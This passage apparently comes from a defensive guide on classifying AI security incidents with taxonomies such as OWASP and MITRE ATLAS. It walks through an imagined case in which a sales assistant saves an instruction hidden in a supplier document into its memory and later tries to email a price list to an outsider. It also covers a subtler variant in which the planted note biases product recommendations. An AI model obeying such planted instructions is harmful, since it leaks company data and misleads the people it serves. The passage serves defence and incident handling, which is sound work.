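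Closed lists also make counts comparable from month to month. A company that uses the same edition to count incidents every month avoids false drops like the one a chart of alerts could show after MITRE split Defense Evasion.

Auditors need fixed categories too, because they can check whether a company has a response plan for each of OWASP's ten risks but not for "anything else that might happen". Laws that require companies to report incidents need definite categories for similar reasons. OWASP's 2026 edition cites specific versions of the other frameworks it maps to, so that the mappings stay correct when those frameworks change.

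An organisation can report and audit with a fixed edition of the taxonomy while its analysts use labels that they can extend at any time. Each incident then needs both kinds of label, and someone has to maintain the mapping between them.

### One attack, with the designs combined

The imaginary sales assistant saved an instruction hidden in a supplier's document and emailed a price list to an outsider four days later. Suppose the company had already combined these designs, but its threat list still had no category for poisoned memory.

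1. **The note.** The assistant reads the document and saves the instruction. No detector recognises it. The system marks the note as untrusted, because it came from outside the company.
2. **The email.** Four days later, the assistant tries to send the price list. An untrusted note has influenced the decision, so the system holds the email and shows the sales manager the note and its source. She refuses permission.
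3. **The record.** An analyst labels the arrival route as a document, the wording as a plain command and the aim as data theft. None of the answers under persistence fits, so he chooses "other", describes what happened and attaches the note. The data-theft label sends the case to the right team, and the description tells them to delete the note.
4. **The review.** The company reviews any "other" case that got as far as an attempted action. The reviewer searches the memory of the company's other assistants and finds two more notes from the same supplier.
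5. **The detector.** The team adds a rule to its written policy that flags outside text telling an assistant to remember an instruction. In a trial on old documents, the rule also flags suppliers who write "please remember to quote this order number". The team narrows the wording and tests it again before using it.
6. **The lists.** The team adds "stored in memory" to its own answers under persistence and relabels the three cases. It finds that ATLAS already has a technique for poisoned memory and records the identifier. If there had been none, it could have submitted one. The monthly report still counts the cases under Prompt Injection in OWASP's 2026 edition, so managers can compare it with earlier months.

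The company could stop the email without the right category, but it had to pay for several things before the attack, including software that tracks the source of each note and a manager with time to read the request properly.

The same process would do much worse if the note had told the assistant to recommend the supplier's products. Recommending products is part of the assistant's job, so the system would have no reason to hold the message, and no analyst would open a case. The company might notice only when its sales figures looked odd. An investigator could then trace the recommendations back to the document, because the system had recorded where the note came from.
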